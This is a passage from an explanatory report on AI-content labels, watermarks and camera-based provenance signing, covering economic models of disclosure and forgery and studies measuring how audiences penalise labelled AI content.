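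The model also leaves out people who want to deceive. Its concealers would all have made a similar post by hand if that paid better. The fraudster has no honest version of his flood picture, and he gains nothing by labeling it. Suppose his fake would earn as much as 100 ordinary posts if it stayed unlabeled, and nothing if the platform caught it. If the detector catches 60% of fakes, the penalty would have to be worth about 67 posts to deter him, around 600 times the penalty that keeps the travel page's owner honest. If the detector catches 95%, a penalty worth about 5 posts would be enough.

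Better detection helps far more against deceivers than modest fines do. But a platform can take no more from a deceiver than his account is worth, and fraudsters expect to lose their accounts. Deceivers can also choose tools that add no mark, which leaves the platform with only its ordinary classifier.

False accusations are a problem too. The detector in the example also mistakes 40% of human-made posts for synthetic ones, and the model assumes that their creators can appeal for free and always win. With the rule and penalty in place, 257 of every 1,000 creators would need to appeal. No platform could run a system like that, and photographers complained about Meta's labels even though the labels carried no penalty. So classifiers alone are a weak basis for punishing anyone, but a watermark is a better one if its detector is strict enough that it almost never finds a mark in human work.

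### Complying in form only

Providers may not have much reason to build such a watermark. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that a company can improve its reputation just by announcing a watermark, without showing that it works. A strong watermark costs more and may drive users to rivals that don't mark their output. A public detector also helps people who want to strip or forge the mark, since they can keep editing a file until the detector finds nothing, while a restricted detector requires the company to manage keys and access securely. Governments may also reverse their policies, as the US did by rescinding an executive order that mentioned watermarking in 2025. A provider acting on these incentives would add a weak mark that few outsiders could test.

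The laws leave room for this. The EU's AI Act requires marks to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", and no standard yet defines how much editing a mark must survive. To test the effect of editing, the three researchers generated five outputs each of text, audio, images and video with openly available watermarking systems, then made routine edits. For text and audio, the detector found the mark in 9 of 10 originals but 1 of 20 edited versions. For images and video, it found the mark in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 edited versions. The samples are tiny, and the image and video systems were Meta's open ones because no deployed system makes its detection scores public. But the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Marking looks much more promising for images and video, such as the travel page's beach, than for text, such as an essay that a student can paraphrase.

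Their remedy has three parts:

- **Standards.** Regulators would set a minimum detection rate at a fixed, low rate of false alarms, measured on a named set of tests. The best score on their draft scorecard requires a detector to catch at least 95% of marked content while wrongly flagging 1% of human work.
- **Audits.** Accredited outsiders would test each system before release, at regular intervals and after any incident. Volkswagen's diesel engines passed the standard laboratory test for years, until independent testers measured them on the road.
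- **Penalties.** Regulators could fine providers that fail or refuse an audit, bar them from regulated sectors or list them publicly.

Deployers who use AI in sensitive settings, such as elections, would pay for the full audit, so developers of open models would not have to. The proposal also bars keys that identify individual users, because they could be used to expose dissidents as well as fraudsters.

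Anthropic's rollout in August 2026 tested some of these arguments. Thousands of people joined the online discussion, and the business press reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though nobody had shown that it worked. These reactions support the claim that marking can drive away a provider's customers. A law that binds every provider should reduce this loss, but as long as OpenAI marks text only in the EU, users elsewhere have an unmarked alternative.

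Many of those users believed that the watermark made Claude's writing worse. Nemecek and colleagues (2026) tested the openly published version of the method on two open models. On prose, it made no more difference than changing the model's random starting point. On code, it lowered correctness by three points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other, and the detector did little better than chance. But outsiders cannot run the same test on Claude, because Anthropic has not released matching outputs with and without the watermark. Outsiders could check one of the company's assurances, that the text contains no hidden characters, and found it to be true. Nemecek and colleagues think that watermarking could become an "empty compliance ritual" unless independent bodies can check the rest.

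Audits would not remove the danger of false confidence. Nemecek and colleagues (2025) attribute it to weak, unaudited marks. Their explanation covers fakes whose marks have worn off, but not fakes from tools that never added any, which look more believable as audited marks improve. European law gives regulators some reach, since it doesn't exempt open-source providers and probably covers many companies outside the EU, according to *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025). But someone who modifies an open model can leave the mark out, and auditors would have no provider to inspect.

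## The case for signing authentic content instead

A photographer who takes a picture of a real flood wants people to know how she made it, so nobody has to force her to disclose it. She only needs a way to prove it. Supporters of signing want her camera to add a signed record of the picture's origin to the file when she takes it. Viewers could then look for proof that a picture is real instead of signs that it is fake.

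Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued for signing authentic content in a 20-slide memo on December 31, 2025. He expects platforms to get worse at spotting AI content as AI improves, and thinks "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media." The version of the memo reprinted in Malik's *What Is Instagram's Adam Mosseri Really Saying in His Year-End Memo* (2026) says camera makers "will" sign images at capture, while the longer version in PetaPixel's *Instagram Head Calls Out Camera Companies for Going in the Wrong Direction* (2026) says they "could".

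A comment under Malik's essay shows why an honest publisher might want a signature. It describes a New Zealand news site that posted an article about homelessness among the elderly, with a picture of a couple in sleeping bags at a bus terminus. Some people replied that the picture was fake and took this as proof that the problem did not exist. The article had statistics and quotes from officials, but the commenter thought these people had never opened it. If a camera took the picture, the site could have used a signature to answer them.

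*On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) gives the fullest argument. A marking scheme needs nearly every AI provider and user in the world to take part, because a deceiver needs only one unmarked model. Cameras come from far fewer companies, in fewer countries, so governments can regulate them more easily. Stripping the watermark from a fake can also let it pass for real, while stripping the signature from a real photograph removes that photograph's proof without giving any to a fake.

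Kherraz points to Blu-ray as a precedent. Companies that make Blu-ray players need a licence to get the keys that unlock protected discs, and the licensing body can shut hacked players out of future releases. But a camera without a signing chip still takes good pictures, so camera makers would need another reason to join. Kherraz expects them to find one as generators improve, because provable authenticity would be something AI companies cannot sell.

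Lisinska and Castro's opposition to mandatory AI labels leads them to a similar policy. They want voluntary labels, in the form of Content Credentials, on all content, and they suggest that government agencies start by signing their own publications. Google has adopted part of the idea. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to every JPEG photo from the built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna want people to sort media by whether it comes with verifiable proof of how it was made, instead of into "AI" and "not AI".

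### From the lens to the reader

Suppose the photographer's camera supports Content Credentials. It holds a private key in a protected chip, and an outside body called a certificate authority has certified that the key belongs to a genuine device. Websites prove their identity to browsers in much the same way. Before Google's certificate authority certifies a key on a Pixel 10, it checks that the phone is genuine, that it started up with an approved version of Android, and that the request comes from a trusted app.

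When a photographer presses the shutter, the camera records what made the picture and, if the photographer allows it, when and where. It adds a hash of the image to this record and signs the result with its key. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* calls this record a "birth certificate". The picture also needs a trusted time-stamp, because signing certificates expire and viewers may check the picture years later. Getting one normally requires an internet connection, but the Pixel 10 can stamp pictures offline using a secure clock that the user cannot reset.

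She then crops and brightens the picture in an editing program, which changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. When she exports the file, a program that supports the standard checks the camera's record, writes a new one that lists her edits and includes the old one, and signs the new record with the program's own key. C2PA recommends adding a record only at significant moments such as creation or export, since each one takes work to sign and gives viewers more to check. If she combines several pictures, the new record includes the record of each.

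The picture then goes to her newspaper, where the chain could easily break. Standard photo management systems cannot keep a permanent history of changes, according to Starling Lab's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire*. The Stanford-based lab worked with Reuters and Canon on a prototype that tracks every permitted edit through the newsroom's existing software.

Finally, a reader opens the picture in an app that supports the standard. The app recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones. If everything matches, it shows a badge, and the reader can open the record to see that a camera took the picture, that someone cropped it, and which newspaper published it. The file usually doesn't include the original, uncropped picture, so the reader can't repeat every check and has to rely on the editing program's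 note that the camera's signature was valid when the program opened the file.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not show that the scene was not staged. If the photographer had paid a family to sit on a roof, her camera would have signed that picture too. The signature also does not show that her caption is true, as C2PA acknowledges. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security analysis, finds that the C2PA specification promises only that software can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. The analysis argues that the specification should make changes to any part of the file detectable and ensure that the camera and the viewer's software agree on the time of signing.

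Signatures can still help with some false captions. Kherraz points out that a signed date and place would immediately expose an old photograph of a different flood. This works only if the photographer leaves that information in the record, and some have good reasons to remove it.

A forger could also generate a picture, display it on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. Kherraz suggests that cameras record depth as well, to help distinguish a flat screen from a real scene such as a flooded street. He also thinks researchers could train models to recognize photographs of screens and prints, a narrower task than recognizing everything AI can make.

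A dishonest editor could also replace the whole image in the last step and sign the result. Kherraz wants apps to let viewers tap the final picture to compare it with the original, but this deters forgers only if enough people tap. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, nothing records the crop, and whoever signs next vouches for it. Trust therefore depends on who signs. Kherraz considers this a weakness of the standard, since a government's signature convinces only people who already trust that government. He wants the camera's hardware to sign so that viewers can believe a picture taken by a stranger.

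None of this works for writing, because no sensor captures it. An author can sign an essay, but the signature does not show whether she wrote it or had a chatbot do it. Kherraz leaves text to watermarks, which are much weaker for text than for images.

### What a false claim has to cost

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why employers might learn something from a diploma even if the course taught nothing useful. If able people find the course easier than others do, only they will think the diploma worth the trouble. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, apply his reasoning to proof that a person made something. Their condition has three parts:

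- **π**, the premium that buyers pay for work they believe is human-made.
- **c_H**, what it costs an honest maker to document that.
- **c_A**, what a false claim costs someone who used AI, including the legal risk and the damage to his reputation.

The proof is informative when **c_A > π > c_H**. Honest makers then gain by offering it, and deceivers lose.

Suppose a photograph proven real earns a premium of 10, signing it costs the photographer 2, and faking a signature costs a forger 15. The photographer gains 8 by signing and the forger would lose 5 by faking, so only real photographs carry signatures, even if no one requires photographers to sign.

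Now suppose somebody finds an easier way to fake signatures, and the cost falls to 6. Forgers then gain 4 from each false claim, so they start signing. In a feed with 600 photographs and 400 fakes, all 1,000 pictures may end up signed, and a signed picture is then only 60% likely to be real, the same as if nothing were signed. If viewers realize this, they will value a signature at 60% of the old premium, or 6. Forgers then only break even, while the photographer's gain drops from 8 to 4. Until viewers realize it, they will trust fakes more than they would have without signatures.

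McGurk and Khachaturov expect AI to make the condition harder to meet. Buyers will pay more for authentic work as synthetic work becomes more common, and false claims will cost less as AI gets better at imitating authentic work. If the premium rose to 16, a forger would gain even at a cost of 15. Verification therefore has to keep improving just to stay as informative as it was.

The cost of a false claim also depends on how many fakes a forger can sign with a stolen key. Suppose he pays 1,500 to extract the key from a camera. If the certificate authority revokes it after 100 fakes, each one has cost him 15, but if it revokes the key after 250, each has cost him only 6. Catching stolen keys quickly therefore matters as much as the strength of the chip. Kherraz gives each device its own keys because the theft of a key shared by thousands of cameras would make all their pictures suspect.

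### When a missing signature starts to count

Signatures let photographers prove that their pictures are authentic, which voluntary AI labels did not. Unraveling could then begin, with the photographers who have the most to gain signing first. Viewers would grow a little more suspicious of unsigned pictures, which would make signing worthwhile for more photographers.

How suspicious viewers should be of an unsigned picture depends on how many honest people sign theirs. Suppose a share *s* of pictures is synthetic, say 0.4, and none of these has a camera's signature. If *a* is the share of authentic pictures without a signature, an unsigned picture is synthetic with probability s / (s + (1 − s)a). Suppose also that viewers value a picture they know is real at 10, one they know is fake at 0, and an unsigned one at 10 times the probability that it is real. The premium for signing is then 10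 minus the value of an unsigned picture.

| Authentic pictures without a signature | All unsigned pictures | Chance that an unsigned picture is synthetic | Premium for signing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (600) | 1,000 | 40% | 4.0 |
| 90% (540) | 940 | 43% | 4.3 |
| 50% (300) | 700 | 57% | 5.7 |
| 10% (60) | 460 | 87% | 8.7 |
| 0% | 400 | 100% | 10.0 |

A sensible viewer ignores a missing signature when only a tenth of photographers sign, but when nine in ten sign, an unsigned picture is probably synthetic. The premium for signed pictures grows as more photographers sign. A photographer whose camera already signs pictures, at a cost of 2, gains from the start. One who would have to buy a new camera, at a cost of 5 per picture, has no reason to sign until a third of the others have.

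Forgery also becomes more tempting as more photographers sign and the premium rises. A false-claim cost of 6 would deter forgers while few people sign, but not once about 56% of photographers had signed and the premium passed 6.

Even in the 87% case, most unsigned pictures aren't deceptive. If 40 of the 400 synthetic pictures are meant to deceive, as in the earlier feed, they make up only 9% of the 460 unsigned pictures. Honest AI users posted most of the others. If those users label 75% of their AI pictures, 190 pictures have neither an AI label nor a signature, and 21% of those are deceptive, compared with 5.5% of unlabeled pictures under labeling alone. Signing would therefore make voluntary AI labels more useful by taking most real photographs out of the unlabeled pool.

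This assumes that viewers do the reasoning, but the people in Jin and colleagues' laboratory game were often not skeptical enough about silence. The process can also stall when some people have no proof to offer, an exception Dye described in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith uses student grades to teach the unraveling result, and the same example can show how strong Dye's effect is. In the example, students' averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and students may show employers a transcript. If every student can get a transcript, everyone with an average above 2.0 ends up showing it.

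Suppose that one student in ten cannot get a transcript, perhaps because the college has closed, and that employers cannot tell which students these are. The unraveling then stops at 2.48. Of every 1,000 students, 100 have no transcript and average 3.0, while 216 have grades below 2.48 and hide their transcripts. Together they average 2.48, so no student who is hiding a transcript would gain by showing it. An excellent student without a transcript loses, because employers treat her as a 2.48. If half of all students could not get a transcript, the unraveling would stop at 2.83, so weak students benefit from every honest student who cannot produce proof.

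Cost can also stop the process, as Grossman warned. Most people who post holiday pictures gain nothing from proving that a camera took them, so they won't buy new equipment or change a setting to prove it. Phones that sign every picture by default avoid this problem, because the owner doesn't have to decide anything.

### Honest people without signatures

As more honest people sign their content, viewers have less reason to believe real content that is unsigned. Suppose a man uses a seven-year-old phone to film police beating a protester and posts the video from an anonymous account. He can't sign it, and he might be afraid to if he could. When nobody signs, viewers who know the numbers in the example give his video a 60% chance of being real. That falls to 13% when 90% of honest people sign.

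In *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), the human rights organization WITNESS asked who signing tools might leave out, whether they could be used to watch people, and what happens if checkmarks "work too well". Its *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) argued that people should not automatically discredit content that lacks verifiable provenance. McGurk and Khachaturov similarly argue that people in informal or low-paid jobs may be least able to afford certification, even when their work depends most on a human being.

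C2PA replies that its standard is optional and royalty-free, and that it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned media less. Its explainer's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials is "Maybe." That is sensible while few people sign, but it conflicts with the economic argument for signing. A missing signature exposes the forger only if viewers trust unsigned media less, and then they would also trust the man's video less. If viewers follow WITNESS's advice, both the man and the forger keep their credibility.

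Viewers can avoid this choice only if they have other evidence about him. In one of C2PA's scenarios, a human rights organization receives signed footage of police violence from a protest, verifies it, removes the details that identify the person who filmed it, and passes it on with its record intact. An organization could also investigate unsigned footage and publish it under its own signature, but this would show only that the organization vouches for it. Mosseri's memo suggests giving viewers more information about the account behind a post, which would help an established activist but not a first-time witness with an anonymous account.

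People who can sign also risk their privacy. If a camera uses one key for everything, anyone who collects pictures from the web can group those with the same key, and a single holiday photo posted under the photographer's name could identify who took the rest. Kherraz proposes giving each chip a set of keys to choose from at random. Google's Pixel 10 goes further by using a new key for every photo, and Google's certificate authority certifies the phone without learning who owns it. C2PA does not require a signer's name, and a photographer can remove the time and place. But removing them also removes the evidence that would have exposed the old flood picture, so the people most at risk can offer only weaker proof.

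These protections depend on companies and governments keeping them. A government could, for example, require every signature to include a name, even if the standard allows signing without one. A C2PA task force has assessed possible harms to groups such as citizen journalists and human rights defenders. A 2026 WITNESS report on Content Credentials describes seven scenarios of abuse and three routes to harm: misuse of regulation, capture of the system's design, and faulty implementation. Journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers are among the most exposed, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026).

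Platforms would also gain power over who is believed. Malik reads Mosseri's memo as a bid to make Instagram the "referee" of what is real. McGurk and Khachaturov warn that platforms could keep the premium for themselves if they control verification and ranking, and they want workers to be able to move their proof between platforms. Content Credentials make this easier, because the proof is stored in the file and any company can build software to read it. But each platform still decides whether to show a badge, and a photographer gains little from signing her work if her audience never sees that she did.

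## Does an AI label cost the person who discloses?

If the travel page's owner is right that labeled posts get fewer views, honest people have a reason to stop labeling, and the more they lose, the stronger the reason. Economists call this loss the disclosure penalty. It can be a loss of belief, trust, attention or income.

In the worked example of Wu and colleagues' model, if the platform doesn't punish concealment, creators do best to hide their use of AI once a label lowers a post's value by about 23%, and to stop using AI once the loss reaches about 49%. The thresholds would change with different assumptions, but voluntary labeling can continue when the penalty is small and might not when it is large. Researchers have measured penalties from zero to more than 60%.

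### Belief in the content

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, describes early experiments with news headlines by Altay and Gilardi (2024). People trusted a headline less and were less willing to share it when it had an AI label, even if it was true or a person had written it. Most participants assumed that AI had done all the work. When the researchers explained that it had only helped, for instance by making the text clearer, the effect disappeared.

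Unlike those participants, the 3,861 British adults in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) were a random sample of the public. Everyone read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning about the policy.

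The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. Part of the penalty may come from surprise, in which case it should shrink as people get used to AI. When Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the survey's estimate of the penalty may already be too high.

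An experiment published in the Journal of Science Communication in 2026 tested whether labels help people tell true posts from false ones. The researchers showed 433 people in China eight health posts that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumors that experts had debunked. Randomly chosen posts carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of the false ones.

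The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective but cold, so a label makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible and a true explanation less credible. A simpler reason may be that the label makes readers less sure of their own judgment. The researchers had picked accurate posts that people already found credible (above 3.5 in a pretest) and false posts that people already doubted (between 1.5 and 2.5), so that doubt would pull both sets of ratings toward the middle.

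Whatever the cause, the label in this experiment hurt the truthful poster and helped the untruthful one. If this held generally, careful people would have more reason than careless ones to stop labeling, which is the adverse selection that Lisinska and Castro's example of the distrusted report points to. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) also found that labels on images lowered belief in true claims. But research summarized in *Unspectacular Feed* found that labels reduced belief in misleading posts, so labels may not help false posts outside China.

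### Trust in the person, and the cost of getting caught

A reader can accept a report as accurate and still think less of the person who used AI to write it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to the business site Verdict. Participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. They consistently had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

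Schilke and Reimann think disclosure lowers trust because people doubt that using AI is a legitimate way to do the job. Trust fell even when the discloser said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear.

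This seems to contradict Altay and Gilardi, who removed the penalty by explaining what the AI had done, but the two sets of participants were judging different things. Someone reading a headline wants to know if it is accurate, so human involvement is reassuring. Someone judging a professor may want to know if she did her own work, and then even a little help from AI counts against her.

AI use damages trust more when someone else exposes it than when the user discloses it. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use. Long and colleagues tested the same comparison in December 2024 on 1,500 US adults, using real health messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some participants saw a badge stating that AI had generated or edited the messages. Others saw no badge, rated the messages, and then read that the CDC had used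 AI and, according to news reports, had decided not to disclose it.

The badge lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale but had little effect on trust in the CDC itself. Revealing the AI use late lowered trust in the agency by half a point more than the badge did. This supports Wu and colleagues' assumption that viewers punish concealment as well as AI use.

Concealing AI use can still be advantageous if discovery is unlikely. Suppose a health agency values a point of message credibility as much as a point of trust. If it loses 0.18 points by disclosing and 0.5 points by being exposed, it does better by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 36%. Long and colleagues' participants did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann likewise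 argue that the threat of exposure can motivate people to disclose if the organization strictly enforces its policy.

### Persuasion

People who write to persuade may lose almost nothing by labeling their messages as AI-generated. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans one message each. They randomly told each participant that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about the author.

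Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label didn't significantly change that effect. Messages with the label moved people 0.11 points more than messages without one (95% CI −1.73 to 1.96), so if the label did weaken the messages, it probably reduced their effect by less than a fifth. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people found the messages or how willing they were to share them. The only exception was that older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

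The study's design probably made a penalty for disclosure harder to detect. Its label called the model an "expert", which is more flattering than most platform labels. Among people who saw no label, 31% already thought AI had written the message and another 30% were unsure, so some readers learned nothing new from the label.

Later work with chatbots, however, supports the result. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterward, and the researchers ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing that the chatbot was trying to persuade did reduce persuasion. In the British survey, too, the label didn't change support for basic income, though it made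 the article seem less accurate.

A campaigner who drafts honest leaflets with AI therefore has little reason to hide it, at least if her only goal is to change minds. For the same reason, a label does little to protect people from a persuasive message that is wrong.

### Money and attention

The largest penalties come from Kickstarter, a website where people fund creative projects by pledging money in advance. Since August 29, 2023, it has required creators to declare their use of AI, and it shows their answers on the project's page. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or after the rule began. They identified AI-related projects, about 15% of the total, by keywords such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT", and measured how funding for these projects changed relative to the others.

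After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers, which works out to roughly a fifth less money per backer. The projects were also 5.7 percentage points less likely to reach their funding goal.

These figures cover every project that mentioned AI, and many probably carried no disclosure. 1,220 projects disclosed, and 1,185 of them matched the keywords. If AI-related projects were as common after the rule as in the whole period, there were about 3,060 of them, so about 39% disclosed. Some of the rest may have hidden their use of AI, and some may have mentioned AI without using it. When Wang and Liang compared projects that disclosed with similar projects, they found much larger losses, about 63% of the money and 47% of the backers.

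By the thresholds in Wu and colleagues' example, a 40% loss would make hiding AI the best choice, and a 63% loss would make a creator stop using it. But Wang and Liang did not run a randomized experiment on the rule. AI tools were spreading quickly in 2023, and a wave of hastily made AI projects would have pulled down the average at about the same time. The two groups of projects followed similar trends before the rule, but that doesn't exclude a change that began alongside it. The comparison of disclosers also assumes that creators told the truth. If the most skilled creators were better at hiding their use of AI, the projects that disclosed it were weaker to begin with.

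*Will Your AI Turn Backers Away?* (Singhal, Kim and Yoon, 2025) also found a penalty for disclosing AI use on Kickstarter, mainly because fewer people backed the projects. The penalty was larger for technology projects. A frank disclosure now also risks drawing the attention of Kickstarter's staff, because the site does not allow projects in which AI output makes up most of the work.

Creators can reduce the loss by describing specifically how they used AI. After the rule, projects with a vague disclosure raised about 84% less than projects with none, while projects with a detailed disclosure raised about 59% less. Wang and Liang then randomly varied the text of real disclosures in online experiments. A specific description of how the creator used AI raised people's willingness to pledge from 3.2 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Effusive praise of AI lowered it from 4.6 to 3.2, because people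 suspected hype. Everyone in these experiments saw some disclosure, so the results can guide wording but can't measure how much creators lose by disclosing rather than staying silent.

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, presented at a US Federal Trade Commission conference, Choi, Ghose and colleagues describe a randomized experiment on real purchases, for which they worked with an Asian car-sales platform for nine months. They divided 152,634 users into seven groups. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. Each of the other six saw a different combination of summary (balanced or only positive) and label (AI, human editor or none).

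When the summary was balanced, the AI label raised the share of car views that led to a request for a dealer appointment from 2.5% to 3.0%, but it cut purchases from 70 to 38. When the summary was only positive, purchases were nearly the same with the label (87) as without it (85), and appointment requests fell slightly.

Choi and colleagues think buyers believed that AI had gone through all the reviews, so they took the summary more seriously, including the weaknesses it listed, which put them off cars with an average price of about $62,000. They infer this partly because the effects were stronger for cars with more reviews. If they are right, the label hurt sales by making the text more credible, and the sellers who lost sales had not written the summary. This tells the travel page's owner little about how viewers would respond to his beaches.

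Purchases also rose from 70 to 97 when the label on the balanced summary credited a human editor, though the statistical evidence for this increase is weaker.

Researchers have less evidence about attention. People who saw the CDC messages with an AI badge learned less from them, which may mean they read less closely. The 17% loss that Long and colleagues report is a drop in the odds of a correct answer. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly on average, so the badge lowered scores by roughly three percentage points. The badge did not change how often people clicked through for more information.

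### Why the results differ

| What people did | Study | Loss after disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated the accuracy of an article | Wang and colleagues | 4% of the scale's range |
| Rated the credibility of health messages | Long and colleagues | 3% of the scale's range |
| Changed their opinion of a policy | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| Pledged money to AI-related projects | Wang and Liang | 40% of funds |
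| Pledged money to projects that disclosed AI | Wang and Liang | 63% of funds |

Part of the gap between ratings and money comes from competition. Suppose 100 people each have $30 to spend on one of two board games that they would otherwise like equally, and an AI label makes one game seem 4% worse. If everyone buys the game they like more, the labeled one sells nothing. Real buyers' tastes differ, so the loss would be smaller, but a mild dislike can still cost a creator a lot when good alternatives are easy to find. Viewers scrolling through a feed choose similarly, so the small penalties in surveys should not reassure the travel page's owner.

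The penalty also depends on what people want from the work. The quality of an argument for paying college athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, but Kickstarter backers are partly paying for a person's skill. In Wang and Liang's experiments, backers rated a creator's competence at 5.8 out of 7 when the creator used AI lightly and 2.6 when the creator relied on it heavily. Their willingness to pledge fell from 4.6 to 1.9. People can also lose trust in a source without doubting its facts. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers trusted articles with an AI label less but still rated them as accurate and fair.

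Readers' assumptions about the label also matter, since many take "AI-generated" to mean that no human checked the work. A small change of wording doesn't correct this. The CDC messages lost as much credibility when the badge read "edited" as when it read "generated". Altay and Gilardi needed an explanation to remove the penalty, and few people would read one under every post. Some viewers may also take an AI label as a warning that the content is false, when an honest creator wants it read only as a description. *Unspectacular Feed* separates labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Warnings do more to discourage people from sharing misinformation, while labels that only mention AI have little effect on whether people intend to engage with a post.

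Most of these studies used text, while much of the dispute over voluntary labels concerns realistic pictures and videos. Someone who posts a picture of a beach is partly claiming that the beach exists, and adding an AI label withdraws that claim. The penalty is therefore probably larger for the travel page's owner than for someone who labels an article.

### Do people hide AI use because of the penalty?

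Almost all of this research is on audiences. The argument that voluntary labels will collapse also depends on creators responding by labeling less, and few researchers have studied creators.

*Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the argument, using data from an online art platform. When the platform made AI labels mandatory, fewer artists evaded them. It later began to detect AI from metadata and add labels automatically, and evasion rose again. Meanwhile, unlabeled works gained engagement and sales. Evasion therefore grew along with the reward for having no label, as the argument predicts. But artists were also learning what the detector looked for, and the data can't easily separate the two causes.

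Other evidence shows that people often don't disclose that they use AI, but it doesn't establish why. In interviews reported in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 of 41 freelancers (39%) would reveal their use of AI only if a client asked, and three would not reveal it at all. Only 8.6% of workers would volunteer the information, while 25.9% of clients expected them to. The freelancers knew that a client who objected could end the contract or demand a refund. But clients rarely gave clear instructions about AI, so some freelancers may have thought that clients didn't mind.

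In the field experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), about 30% of workers asked the researchers to remove information about their reliance on AI from their feedback. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) describes a more anonymous setting, in which 208 people wrote descriptions for an experiment. When asked, 13 admitted to using a tool like ChatGPT. When offered $1 for correctly predicting whether a detector would flag their text, 29 expected it to. Some of the 29 may have expected a false alarm, but the gap suggests that people under-report AI use even when they have no customers to lose.

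None of these researchers varied the penalty and then measured whether people disclosed less. A platform could do this using posts whose files carry a hidden mark identifying them as AI-made, whether or not the creator disclosed it. It could randomly assign creators to get either a prominent label or one in the options menu, then compare views and disclosure rates over several months. Detecting a fall in the disclosure rate from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 creators in each group. The platform would also have to switch off automatic labels for those creators, since otherwise they would gain nothing by not disclosing.

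Meta may already have data that partly answers this question. In 2024 it replaced its "Made with AI" label with the milder "AI info", changing the likely penalty for disclosing for everyone at once. Its records of how many people ticked the disclosure box before and after could show whether a milder label gets more people to disclose.

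## Do readers trust unlabeled content more when other content is labeled?

Cooke thinks optional labels are worse than none because viewers start to take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. If he is right, every honest label makes the fraudster's flood picture slightly more believable. Psychologists found a similar reaction before platforms had AI labels, when they studied the warnings Facebook began attaching to false news stories after the 2016 US election.

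### Warnings on false headlines

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 5,271 Americans to judge the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half fabricated. One randomly chosen group saw no warnings. For the other group, six of the fabricated headlines carried Facebook's notice, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines that carried it by 0.032 and raised the perceived accuracy of headlines that didn't by 0.011. This increase, called the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the decrease, and about the same size for fabricated headlines as for true ones.

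This reaction can be reasonable. Suppose a reader believes that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers put warnings on half of the false ones and none of the true ones. Of 100 headlines, 50 are false and 25 of those get a warning. The remaining 75 include all 50 true ones, so a headline without a warning is 67% likely to be true. In general, if t is the share of headlines that are true and q is the share of false ones that get a warning, the chance that a headline without a warning is true is t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − q)). Pennycook and colleagues proved that belief in headlines without a warning still rises in a version of this model where fact-checkers sometimes make mistakes.

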